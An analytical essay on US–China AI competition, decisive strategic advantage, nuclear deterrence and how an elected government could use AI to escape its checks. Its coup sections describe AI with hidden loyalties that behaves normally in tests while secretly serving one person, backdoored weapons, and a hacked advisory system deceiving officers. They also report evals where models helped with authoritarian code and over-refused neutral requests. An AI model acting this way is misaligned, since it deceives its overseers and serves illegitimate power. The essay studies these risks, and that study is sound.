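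A host government could use such chips in ways their suppliers did not intend. It could run open-weight models on them, including Chinese ones, to watch its own population. It could rent them to Chinese companies, as data centres in Southeast Asia already do. It could also seize American-run data centres, as Amodei fears. None of this would put the host in the lead. Frontier training runs grow about fourfold a year, so if the host could no longer replace its chips, its computing power relative to those runs would halve about every six months. Hosting matters mainly because it can add to China's supply of compute and because it gives smaller autocracies the means for repression at home.

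McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owns and runs a data centre with a large cluster of AI chips outside China. He expects that to change if Beijing allows large imports of H200s. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba have data centres across the developing world.

### From the evidence to a forecast

The published forecasts mostly favour the United States, but they cover different things. AI Futures Project expects the gap between the United States and China to stay about the same size. It bases this on its projected compute shares through 2027, on chip spending in China that is a quarter of the American level, and on its estimate that computing costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. Epoch compares two chip companies, forecasting that Huawei will not catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Anthropic gives no probabilities for its two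 2028 scenarios, and CNAS aims to describe a world with AGI, not to predict who builds it.

The wording of a forecasting question can change the estimated probability severalfold. One surprising release could give a Chinese developer the highest-scoring model on a public index on 31 December 2028, but leading for a full year would be much harder. Neither result would establish that China could set terms for other countries, which is what supremacy means. It is safer to estimate the chance of supremacy in two steps, first the chance that China takes the lead at all, and then the chance that its lead becomes broad and lasting enough to set those terms.

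As an illustration, someone who accepts most of the evidence above might put the first chance at 10% by the end of 2028 and the second at 20%. Multiplying them gives a 2% chance of Chinese supremacy by that date. For the period to 2035, the same person might choose 35% and 30%, or about 10% overall, because China could by then have enough of its own memory and chipmaking machines. Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The first in each pair depends mainly on chips, and the second on whether AI speeds up its own development enough to turn a narrow lead into a wide one.

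Near-parity, with China some months behind, is far more likely than either figure, and on most readings it describes the world of 2026.

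## Whether a lead would become lasting dominance

A lead of a few months is dangerous only if its holder can turn it into power over other countries before they catch up. The extreme case is decisive strategic advantage, meaning power that no rival or coalition could resist. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale counts a state as having this advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A state could set terms for countries without nuclear weapons long before it could do that.

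The argument that a lead would become decisive has four steps: AI speeds up AI research, the leading country pulls further ahead as a result, its better AI gives it military or economic superiority, and its rivals fail to copy, steal, sabotage or deter in time. If each step had an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance, though these odds are only illustrative. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions what such an advantage would look like and how intelligent an AI would have to be to provide it.

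### The research feedback loop

Amodei bases the first step on what he sees inside Anthropic. AI writes much of the company's code, which speeds up work on the next model. In January 2026 he thought one generation of AI might be building the next on its own within a year or two.

The best available estimate of this effect is more modest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if laboratories added no more researchers or chips. Better AI makes research more productive, but each discovery also tends to make the next one harder to find. Which effect wins depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Progress accelerates by itself if

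direct effect of past discoveries + (effect of efficiency on AI's abilities × effect of those abilities on research) > 1.

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as the easy discoveries run out. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has been well below 1, so whether the total reaches 1 depends on how much AI adds.

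Cunningham and colleagues measured this loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on reported gains in engineers' output, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop exists but falls short of that threshold. They call this a rough estimate and say that the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold soon.

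Below the threshold, a leader still benefits, because 9% per point is a large gain and laboratories are adding chips and staff. The speed of progress is also a poor guide to whether a laboratory has crossed the threshold. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and it can start feeding on itself before anyone notices an acceleration.

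The loop could break because AI can propose ideas much faster than a laboratory can test them. Tests need chips, and Cunningham and colleagues also mention shortages of data and of human judgement about which ideas are worth trying. If chips are the bottleneck, the United States will benefit most from the loop because it has most of the chips. China might take the lead but find it much harder to extend than the United States would.

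### What a six-month lead could become

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when AI triples the pace of the leader's research. The rival needs six months to reach the point where the leader was when the speed-up began. In that time, the leader makes 18 months of progress at the old rate. The gap after that depends on whether the rival's research also triples in pace once it has equally good models. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the old rate.

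| Months since the speed-up began | Rival never speeds up | Rival speeds up after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 15 | 36 | 18 |

If the rival speeds up too, the gap in ability triples to 18 months of progress at the old rate, then stops growing. The rival is still six calendar months behind, because it now makes that much progress in six months. If the rival never speeds up, the gap reaches three years of progress at the old rate after 15 months.

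Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A six-month lead would grow to three years only if the rival was shut out of a threefold speed-up for 15 months, or if the speed-up was sixfold. The threefold figure is an assumption, and holding it constant for that long overstates the leader's gains if discoveries are getting harder to make.

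### From better models to power

Marines would beat swordsmen because factories had already made their rifles and instructors had taught them to shoot. A country with a better AI model would still have to make the weapons and train forces to use them. Amodei imagines 100 million AI geniuses in a datacenter, with 10 million assigned to weapons research and another 10 million to making drones, but it is unclear how fast their designs could become an army.

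The political scientist James Fearon expects delays at every stage. His chapter in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, gives the example of a brilliant design for a drone swarm. Someone still has to set up the factories, and the armed forces have to learn to use the weapon, which involves thousands of small decisions by people whose interests conflict. Jeffrey Ding's history of slow diffusion also suggests there would be delays.

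Slow construction matters even more when the lead is short. If a drone plant takes two years to build and the rival is six months behind, the rival will match the leader's current model 18 months before the plant opens. It can use that time to design a defence or start a plant of its own. The leader's faster research does not help much here, because it doesn't speed up physical steps such as setting concrete.

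CNAS likewise finds that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The AI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases a country might not be able to turn AGI into power at all. CNAS describes five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, political upheaval and loss of control over the AI. Loss of control, at least, could leave the leader worse off than its rival.

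Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, expects no clear winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that an advantage in one part of AI does not automatically carry over to the others. He thinks the United States will most likely lead in the most advanced models and services, while China leads in spreading cheaper systems abroad and in putting AI into machines and factories. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that superintelligence would be decisive. He warns that China might do better once compute stops being the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more generating capacity and revives its manufacturing.

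RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, uses eight scenarios to explore how the outcome might depend on who develops AGI. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others trailing. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens US rivals, especially China. In another, the world halts development after a large-scale AI malfunction. The scenarios show that the same technology could either concentrate power or spread it, though they are not forecasts.

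Cyber operations are the main exception to the argument that slow factories would keep a lead from becoming dominance. Fearon accepts that a country able to disable an enemy's command systems while protecting its own could fight much better, at least for a while. He also thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Overall, he expects AI to favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. But a short lead might still decide a regional war, which would give the winner territory and a good deal of influence without making it unbeatable.

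### The nuclear limit

Even a much stronger army is of limited use against a country with a secure second strike, meaning one that could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts point out that the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia and still cannot impose its will on it. Fearon uses the even more lopsided case of North Korea. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weak country that cares enough can outbid a strong one.

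Amodei is not sure that nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI. The AI might locate submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also attack with a swarm of drones, expecting that the defender would not use nuclear weapons even if it was losing. Or the aggressor might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that there was never a moment for a nuclear response. Amodei presents these as possibilities, but says the stakes are too high to assume they won't happen.

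Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because they cost too much. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites that see 200 metres underwater in clear weather, and underwater drones that track the submarines they find. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike.

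Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, and the side with the interceptors gains the advantage once they cost $100,000. That would take a hundredfold fall, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, research and administration make up between half and about 70% of spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale has some evidence that parts could get cheaper, since a navigation device that can sell for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

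Fearon's objection would apply even if the hardware were free. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse it. If it took a thousand independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be about 37%. Backup systems would improve those odds, but the attacker could not know by how much. The defender also has cheap ways to lower the attacker's odds. It could deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide nuclear devices in the attacker's country before any war. Fearon passes on a suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and the United States in Lake Superior, where no enemy could hunt them.

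Fearon has the stronger case, at least for this decade. The satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes would take years to deploy, and other countries would see them going up. His argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, but a rival six months behind would get the same savings six months later. Only a lead of several years would give the leader enough time to deploy them.

Nuclear deterrence works less well when the defender has less at stake. Fearon's auction implies that a nuclear power will not risk its cities for something it cares little about, so its weapons protect its capital much better than they protect a distant ally. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Deterrence therefore makes global conquest unlikely, but it does much less to prevent supremacy over weaker states.

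### What the side that is behind can do

A rival can also try to stop the lead from growing. Distillation already helps Chinese laboratories keep up, and theft could close the gap almost immediately. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model and do research with it. Because China has fewer chips, theft would help it less than it would help the United States if China were ahead.

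Sabotage is riskier. Pimpale's list of options includes disrupting the leader's supply chain, poisoning its training data and interfering with training runs. He thinks direct attacks on datacentres or researchers would probably start a war. All these measures have to come early, because a leader that is far ahead already has its powerful models. CNAS wants the US government to run an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from building AGI. Chinese planners have the same reason to consider when to stop the United States. Karl Mueller points out, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that threats of retaliation may not deter covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it.

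The most dangerous response is a military attack before the lead becomes decisive. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. They add that even unfounded fear of a first strike can make governments quick to use force in a crisis. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear once a crisis has begun.

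Pursuing decisive advantage could therefore cause a war without producing the advantage. This is one reason *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. By contrast, Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because she sees the greatest danger in a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other has.

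### The same advantage in Washington

The four steps do not depend on which country leads. If a lead in AI would give China the power to overwhelm everyone else, an American lead would give the same power to the United States, and in practice to its president, who commands the armed forces and directs the intelligence agencies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might justify an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would endanger liberal democracy. Fearon likewise sees little sense in racing for the godlike powers described in the most extreme forecasts, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with them.

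Amodei accepts much of this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warns of a "surprise seizure of power" and doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI. He still wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead, provided its members keep strong safeguards at home. His argument therefore depends on those safeguards restraining a government with an advantage no other country could resist.

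Anyone who believes all four steps should also expect the United States to be more likely than China to gain a decisive advantage, since it is ahead and has most of the chips. The earlier illustration gave China a 10% chance of taking the lead by the end of 2028. If a lead was equally likely to become decisive for either country, an American decisive advantage would be up to nine times as likely as a Chinese one. With the 35% chance for 2035, it would be up to about twice as likely. These ratios describe who would hold the power, not whether a president would use it against the checks on his office. If the United States could be trusted not to misuse that power, its advantage would be worth having even at those odds.

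If any step from a lead to lasting dominance fails, China poses less danger. A Chinese lead would then mean stronger hackers, better weapons and perhaps a greater threat to Taiwan, and the 20% chance that a lead won by 2028 would grow into supremacy would start to look high. Developers would also have less reason to hurry. They would still have reasons to supply democratic armed forces, but they could take a few more months to negotiate limits without risking permanent defeat. A company that cites decisive advantage to justify speed cannot consistently treat the president's access to the same systems as routine procurement.

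The danger at home would shrink less, though. Second-strike forces and rival laboratories protect countries from one another, but courts and newspapers have no comparable defense against their own government. An American agency could search citizens' records without any lead, even though a six-month lead may be far too small to coerce Beijing.

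## How an elected government could use AI to escape its checks

An American president would need the help of many officials to defy a court or overturn an election, and some of them would refuse. Dictatorships are a good place to see how much such refusals restrain a ruler, because dictators face few other checks.

### Why rulers depend on the people around them

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik looked at dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process. He could establish the cause in 303 cases. Regime insiders, meaning members of the inner circle, the government or the security forces, removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

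Insiders can also decide whether an uprising succeeds. In Romania in 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse the crowds. Once protests had spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest.

Svolik's total probably overstates insiders' role in removing autocrats today. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have accounted for a smaller share of removals since the Cold War, and popular revolts for a larger one. The data also leave out elected leaders, whose colleagues can usually wait for the next vote to remove them.

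In Svolik's theory, a dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening to replace him. A few rulers, such as Stalin, took power from their allies step by step until that threat was no longer credible. Svolik expects this to be rare because each step risks a rebellion. It might become less rare if AI did the allies' work, since the ruler would need fewer allies and those who remained would be less able to threaten him.

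Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, a study of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, explains how insiders choose sides. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his central claim that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on a guess about them. The side with more guns or more public support can therefore lose. Australian Outlook explains that officers join whichever side they expect to win because they don't want to end up with the losers or start a civil war. Plotters try to make success look certain, often by seizing the main radio station. High rank helps but doesn't guarantee success. According to The Strategy Bridge, the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though all the high-level officers supported it.

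An elected leader who wants to defy the constitution needs help from people who would refuse. He could use AI to do their work or to mislead them about what everyone else is doing.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, cyber attack and political strategy. It identifies three risk factors.

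One way is through an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which puts his instructions ahead of the law and everyone else's instructions. Nobody has to be planning a coup to build one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers while tensions with a rival are rising. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. The omission is easy to defend, since the head of state lawfully commands the army. It does no harm until he gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out.

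AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A developer could train a model to behave normally in every test while secretly serving one person. If that model helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, eventually to the systems an army uses. In April 2025, Forethought thought such deception was still basic and easy to discover. It worried about a later stage, when AI does most of the research inside a company and outside auditors have weaker AI than the company they audit. Forethought considers company executives the most likely culprits, so hidden loyalties are mainly a danger to elected governments. They become a form of domestic executive misuse if a president has an ally running an AI laboratory or puts AI development under his own officials.

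Exclusive access gives a few people capabilities nobody else can match. An official with the only copy of a superhuman hacking system could break into military networks. An official with the best legal and political advice could find weak points in a constitution before anyone else thought to defend them. Withholding a dangerous model from the public for safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, keeps it from criminals but can make this problem worse, because fewer people are able to compete with those who have it.

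All three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought wrote about them. Forethought said AI was then too limited to help much with a coup. Mythos Preview suggests that this judgement is out of date for hacking, but it still holds for robots that could replace soldiers.

### A coup or a slow erosion

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: exploiting a flawed command structure, activating a loyalty hidden in the AI, hacking the weapons, or secretly building a new force. The first three would work only after armed forces had widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. Deployment would not have to be universal, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. The fourth would need factories that run almost without people.

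Singh's theory suggests a limit to that precedent, because it holds that the rest of the army stays out when its officers believe the plotters have already won. Officers who saw robots surrounding the legislature might instead conclude that the president could no longer rely on his own soldiers.

An elected government could use AI to turn its existing legal powers against its opponents. Governments often have powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax agency can investigate 1,000 people a year. If AI did most of the work, the agency could examine every donor to the opposition, and it would probably find real violations by some of them. Courts might uphold each case even though the agency had chosen its targets for political reasons.

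Replacing employees with AI would also remove people who might refuse orders or leak information. Forethought is especially concerned about this in institutions that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. It also argues that a government funded mainly by taxes on a few AI companies might become less accountable to its citizens, as governments funded mainly by oil revenue tend to be.

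Opponents have more time to resist gradual erosion than a coup, and for much of that time they can still use courts and elections. But many of the steps are legal, and no single step makes it clear to all officials at once that they should refuse. Officials who would all resist a coup may accept each small step because everyone around them seems to accept it.

### A president who loses an election and tries to stay

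Suppose an American president loses an election in early November and decides not to leave office. His term ends at noon on 20 January, which gives him ten or eleven weeks. He needs the help of at least six groups, and the table gives a rough judgement of how far AI in late 2026 could replace each.

| Group | What he needs from them | Could current AI replace them? | What full replacement would take | What would remain as a check |
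|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Lawsuits and official opinions against the result | Most of the drafting, but not the signature | Courts that accept filings from software | Judges, who can reject the claims |
| Prosecutors | Investigations of election officials and rivals | No, though it can search records and draft charges | A law letting software bring charges | Grand juries, judges and defence lawyers |
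| Analysts | Reports of fraud or foreign interference | Most of the sorting and writing | Officials who trust reports that no person vouches for | Paper ballots, state records and outside experts |
| Police | Arrests, ballot seizures and crowd control | No, though it can help to choose targets | Reliable robots that can work among people | State and city forces outside his command |
| Soldiers | Control of the capital | No | Large numbers of autonomous weapons that obey him | Other units and their commanders |
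| Technical staff | Control of databases, networks and AI systems | Partly, since it can write and run code | AI administrators that hold all the credentials | Suppliers who can cut off service, and separate state systems |

AI is most useful to an elected leader for paperwork. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and a small team with good models could write a plausible election fraud complaint about each of them within days. A decade ago this would have taken hundreds of willing lawyers and analysts, some of whom would have leaked the plan. But a complaint has no force until a judge or an election official accepts it, and AI does not replace them. The leader might still gain from delay if the courts could not rule on the complaints in time.

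The fewer officials a plan needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop it. Suppose a plan needs 100 officials, any one of whom could stop it by refusing, and each has a 95% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number needed to ten, the chance rises to about 60%. Real officials watch one another, and a president can often replace one who refuses, so 100 officials provide less protection than this calculation implies, though still more than ten would.

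The table also suggests that he would fail unless enough police and soldiers chose to help him. So in late 2026, AI that deceives people is a nearer danger than AI that replaces them. Forethought imagines an army whose officers mostly take strategic advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This plot doesn't require robots, but it does require officers to rely heavily on one system.

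Ordinary fakes would probably be less effective. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters should seize the major TV or radio stations and shut down the ones they aren't using, so that only their account goes out. Fake videos add more accounts, which could leave officers unsure whom to believe and with little reason to think the president has already won.

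### What a government can already know about its critics

Both the losing president and the patient one need to know whom to pressure. The government can lawfully hold much of that information, because American law mainly restricts how the government obtains information and sets fewer limits on what it can infer from it.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. Federal agencies have concluded that they may still buy similar records from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information from sources such as phone apps. Amodei calls this a loophole.

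A government agency can also record a speech at a rally or save a podcast without a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public (*Katz v. United States*, 1967). A quiet conversation on a park bench may be protected, because federal wiretap law covers conversations that people reasonably expect nobody to intercept.

Until recently, agencies had too few people to go through such material, as the Stasi did. If a year of rallies, council meetings and podcasts in one state came to 100,000 hours, an analyst who listened for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to hear it all. Software could transcribe the recordings in days, list everyone who criticised the president, and match the names to location records that show whom they met. An agency could assemble this file without asking for a warrant, which a judge might well have refused.

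Some laws restrict what records agencies keep and how they use them. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement. The Constitution forbids the government from punishing people for criticising it, but victims have to prove that motive and may never learn that an agency has a file on them.

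Amodei proposes closing the data-broker loophole. This would stop agencies from buying more records, but they could keep the ones they already had unless the law required deletion, and it would not affect recordings of public speech. He also wants anyone facing regulatory or legal action to have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. This would help a county election official who has a week to answer a 900-page complaint, but not someone who loses a job after an official makes a private phone call, because no formal action begins. An equally capable model also wouldn't give the defendant the government's data or the money to run as many copies.

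### Whether models refuse

If AI replaces officials who might have refused an illegal order, one remedy is to make the AI refuse too. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to act illegally even when it would benefit the people they work for. The proposal borrows from the law on human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer wants. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

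In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andy Hall tested how five models respond to such requests, using 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as tracking down protest organisers or spreading disinformation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with about half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

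The differences almost disappeared when Hall presented the task as routine programming. The code was plainly part of an authoritarian project, but the request itself was harmless, and all five models complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database. A rare exception was Opus 4.6's refusal to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

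Hall used language models as judges and had not yet checked their scores against human ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Developers have since released newer models. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now uses the scenarios to train and evaluate its models and that Claude Opus 4.8 scored better. But a model trained on the scenarios may have learned to recognise the test, so Hall wants future scenarios kept secret.

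The programming result matters most for this comparison because governments give technical staff their work in small pieces. A person who fixes a database over several months will probably find out what it is for, but a model that sees one file for ten minutes may not. Training models to examine the whole project would help, but Hall also presents the case against expecting them to judge it. The same request can come from an honest agency or a repressive one, and a model that refused everything suspicious would be useless to both and would let a private company overrule an elected government.

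*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else. When the user wanted to gain power at another party's expense, the models refused 23.6% of the time. The rate was 13.8% if the loser was an individual and 41.3% if it was a society. The requests mentioned no method and excluded illegal means, so helping was often reasonable, and these figures do not show that models would help with most coups. The models also refused 20.3% of control requests that shifted no power, which suggests that some of the refusals reflect general caution.

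The models' average refusal rates for the power-related requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, so an official who dislikes one model's refusals can look for a more compliant model. The odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab were also roughly double when the request came from an AI agent instead of a person. This might slow down a government in which AI systems gave one another instructions, unless someone told the agents to pose as humans.

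AI models seem less likely to refuse requests for propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on material from more than 2,100 influence operations linked to authoritarian states and found that most would help at least some of the time. Those operations targeted people in other countries, but a government could use the same skills on its own voters.

These tests measure how models respond to users outside the company. They do not cover what a president could do with a version stripped of its safeguards, or with a developer willing to retrain the model for him. Even a model with its safeguards intact would have trouble in a constitutional crisis. The losing president's Justice Department would issue an opinion that his orders were legal, the courts might not have ruled yet, and a model trained to obey the law would have to decide whose reading to accept.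 A specific rule such as "Do not help anyone exercise the powers of the presidency after their term has ended" would be easier to apply than "follow the law" because it leaves less room for argument, but someone would have to think of each such rule in advance.

### Safeguards outside the model

Because a model's refusals can fail, Forethought also wants to spread control of AI among several institutions. It recommends sharing powerful systems with auditors, the legislature and representatives of all major parties to prevent exclusive access. Congress could then test the president's claims with equally good analysis. But every additional user makes a leak more likely, which is a serious drawback when the system can design weapons or break into networks. Better analysis also doesn't give a court the means to enforce its rulings, because the federal marshals who do so work for the Justice Department,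 which is part of the executive.

Using several suppliers would protect well against hidden loyalties, because one corrupted company could not control the whole army. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all use the same developer's AI to design their weapons, or the weapons might share a backdoor or vulnerability. Using several suppliers does much less to restrain a president who gives his orders openly. It may even help him, since he can switch to a company that sets fewer conditions, as xAI did when it accepted the Pentagon's clause.

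For autonomous weapons, Amodei suggests giving the courts or a legal review panel an "off switch", training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. Forethought suggests a remote switch written in ordinary code, so that it works regardless of what the neural network has learned. If the executive's own technicians maintain the switch, he can have them disconnect it. A switch outside his control is safer against domestic misuse, but generals will worry that an enemy could trigger it during a war. A plotter who captured it could also shut down the forces that stayed loyal to the constitution. Judges would also have to act within hours, when they normally take weeks.

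A determined leader could try to remove any of these safeguards before using AI against his opponents. Forethought accepts this but thinks the safeguards would still help, because a government cannot change a supplier's contract by itself, other powerful people would resist losing their access, and some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The last argument is plausible for a president who has just lost an election and has eleven weeks left in office, but weaker for one who has spent years preparing.

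Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons at home, for police as well as soldiers. In Forethought's more detailed version, such weapons could operate only abroad or against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, and human soldiers would deal with any domestic revolt. The government would still own the weapons and might be able to lift the restriction with a software update. A president could also try to use the exception for invaders by claiming that his opponents were working for a foreign power. The ban's main advantage is that a violation would be hard to hide. If armed drones flew over an American city, officers across the country would see them at the same time, and each would know that the others had seen them.

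## How likely that misuse is in a democracy

Political scientists have counted how often democracies break down, meaning that their elections are no longer free and fair enough for them to count as democracies. One method implies that the United States is in almost no danger, and another implies that most democracies fail once they start to decline. These results can be reconciled, and together they give a starting rate to adjust up or down, first for the record of recent governments and then for AI.

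### Breakdown in the historical record

Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, used historical data to estimate how a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown varies with its economy and its past. Poor, new democracies fail fairly often, but the estimated risk for the United States is extremely low because it is rich and has a long democratic history. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021), puts that risk far below the estimate for any democracy that has failed. Treisman still considers an erosion in the quality of American democracy quite plausible, according to *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of one of his talks from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

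Estimates like this involve some extrapolation because so few rich democracies have failed. A personal blog post, Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, puts the yearly risk in the US at 0.2% to 1%. That is about 10,000 times the figure it attributes to the political scientist Adam Przeworski, which implies a figure of around one in two million. The post uses 1,076 years of democracy and questions how many of them are independent. If none of those years ended in a breakdown, a yearly risk of up to about 0.3% would still fit the record. But the years are not fully independent, because a recession can hit many countries at once and one year in a country's history resembles the next. If the 1,076 years carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, a risk of 1.5% would fit too. A blog is a weak source, but the statistical point is sound, and it means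 nobody can establish a risk of one in two million from the historical record alone.

The alarming result comes from *How democracies prevail* (2021), by Vanessa Boese and colleagues. The article studies democracies already in decline, using ratings from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on several scales from 0 to 1. A decline counts only if a country's score for electoral democracy falls by at least 0.1 in total. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of such declines since 1900, according to a V-Dem policy brief, and in 41 of the 49 cases (84%) since 1994 whose outcome is known. The 2021 article lists 59 declines since 1993 and 36 breakdowns, a lower share (61%) because some of the declines were still going on.

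*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studies "democratic turnarounds", in which a country declines and then soon becomes more democratic again. In a later presentation, Nord (2025) counts 198 declines between 1900 and 2023, 102 of which (52%) turned around. This is compatible with an 80% breakdown rate because Nord's total includes autocracies that became harsher, and because a country can lose its democracy and regain it a few years later. Many countries that recovered soon began to decline again.

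| Study | Cases | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treisman | Democracies, compared by economic development and democratic history | Yearly risk of breakdown | Extremely low for the United States |
| Boese and colleagues | Democracies already in substantial decline, since 1900 | Share that broke down | About 80% |
| Nord | Declines in democracies and autocracies, 1900–2023 | Share that turned around | 52% |

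Treisman's rate covers every year in which a democracy might fail, including the great majority in which nothing happens, while Boese's covers only countries already in serious decline. If one rich democracy in 200 began a serious decline each year and 80% of those broke down, the yearly risk of breakdown would be 0.4%, which is much closer to Treisman's rate than to Boese's.

The 80% also overstates the danger to a country that has just begun to slip, because the data exclude declines that are stopped early, such as one that the courts halt after a drop of 0.05. Wealth helps explain the rest of the disagreement. Boese and colleagues find that richer democracies are less likely to start declining, but no more likely to survive a decline once it starts. Strong courts and a history of strong democratic institutions do make democracies more resilient, and the United States has had both.

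Neither study was designed to measure domestic executive misuse, most of which falls short of breakdown. Kaufman (2025) points out that counts of breakdowns omit the much larger number of cases in which a democracy deteriorated but survived. He cites Treisman's own observation that the share of countries that are democracies of any kind is close to its record high, while the share that are liberal democracies has fallen from 24% to 19% since 2010. Liberal democracies protect individual rights and constrain the executive as well as holding elections.

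### How a yearly risk adds up

A small yearly risk can become a considerable one over the life of a technology. If the risk is p each year, the chance of at least one breakdown in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Over 4 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
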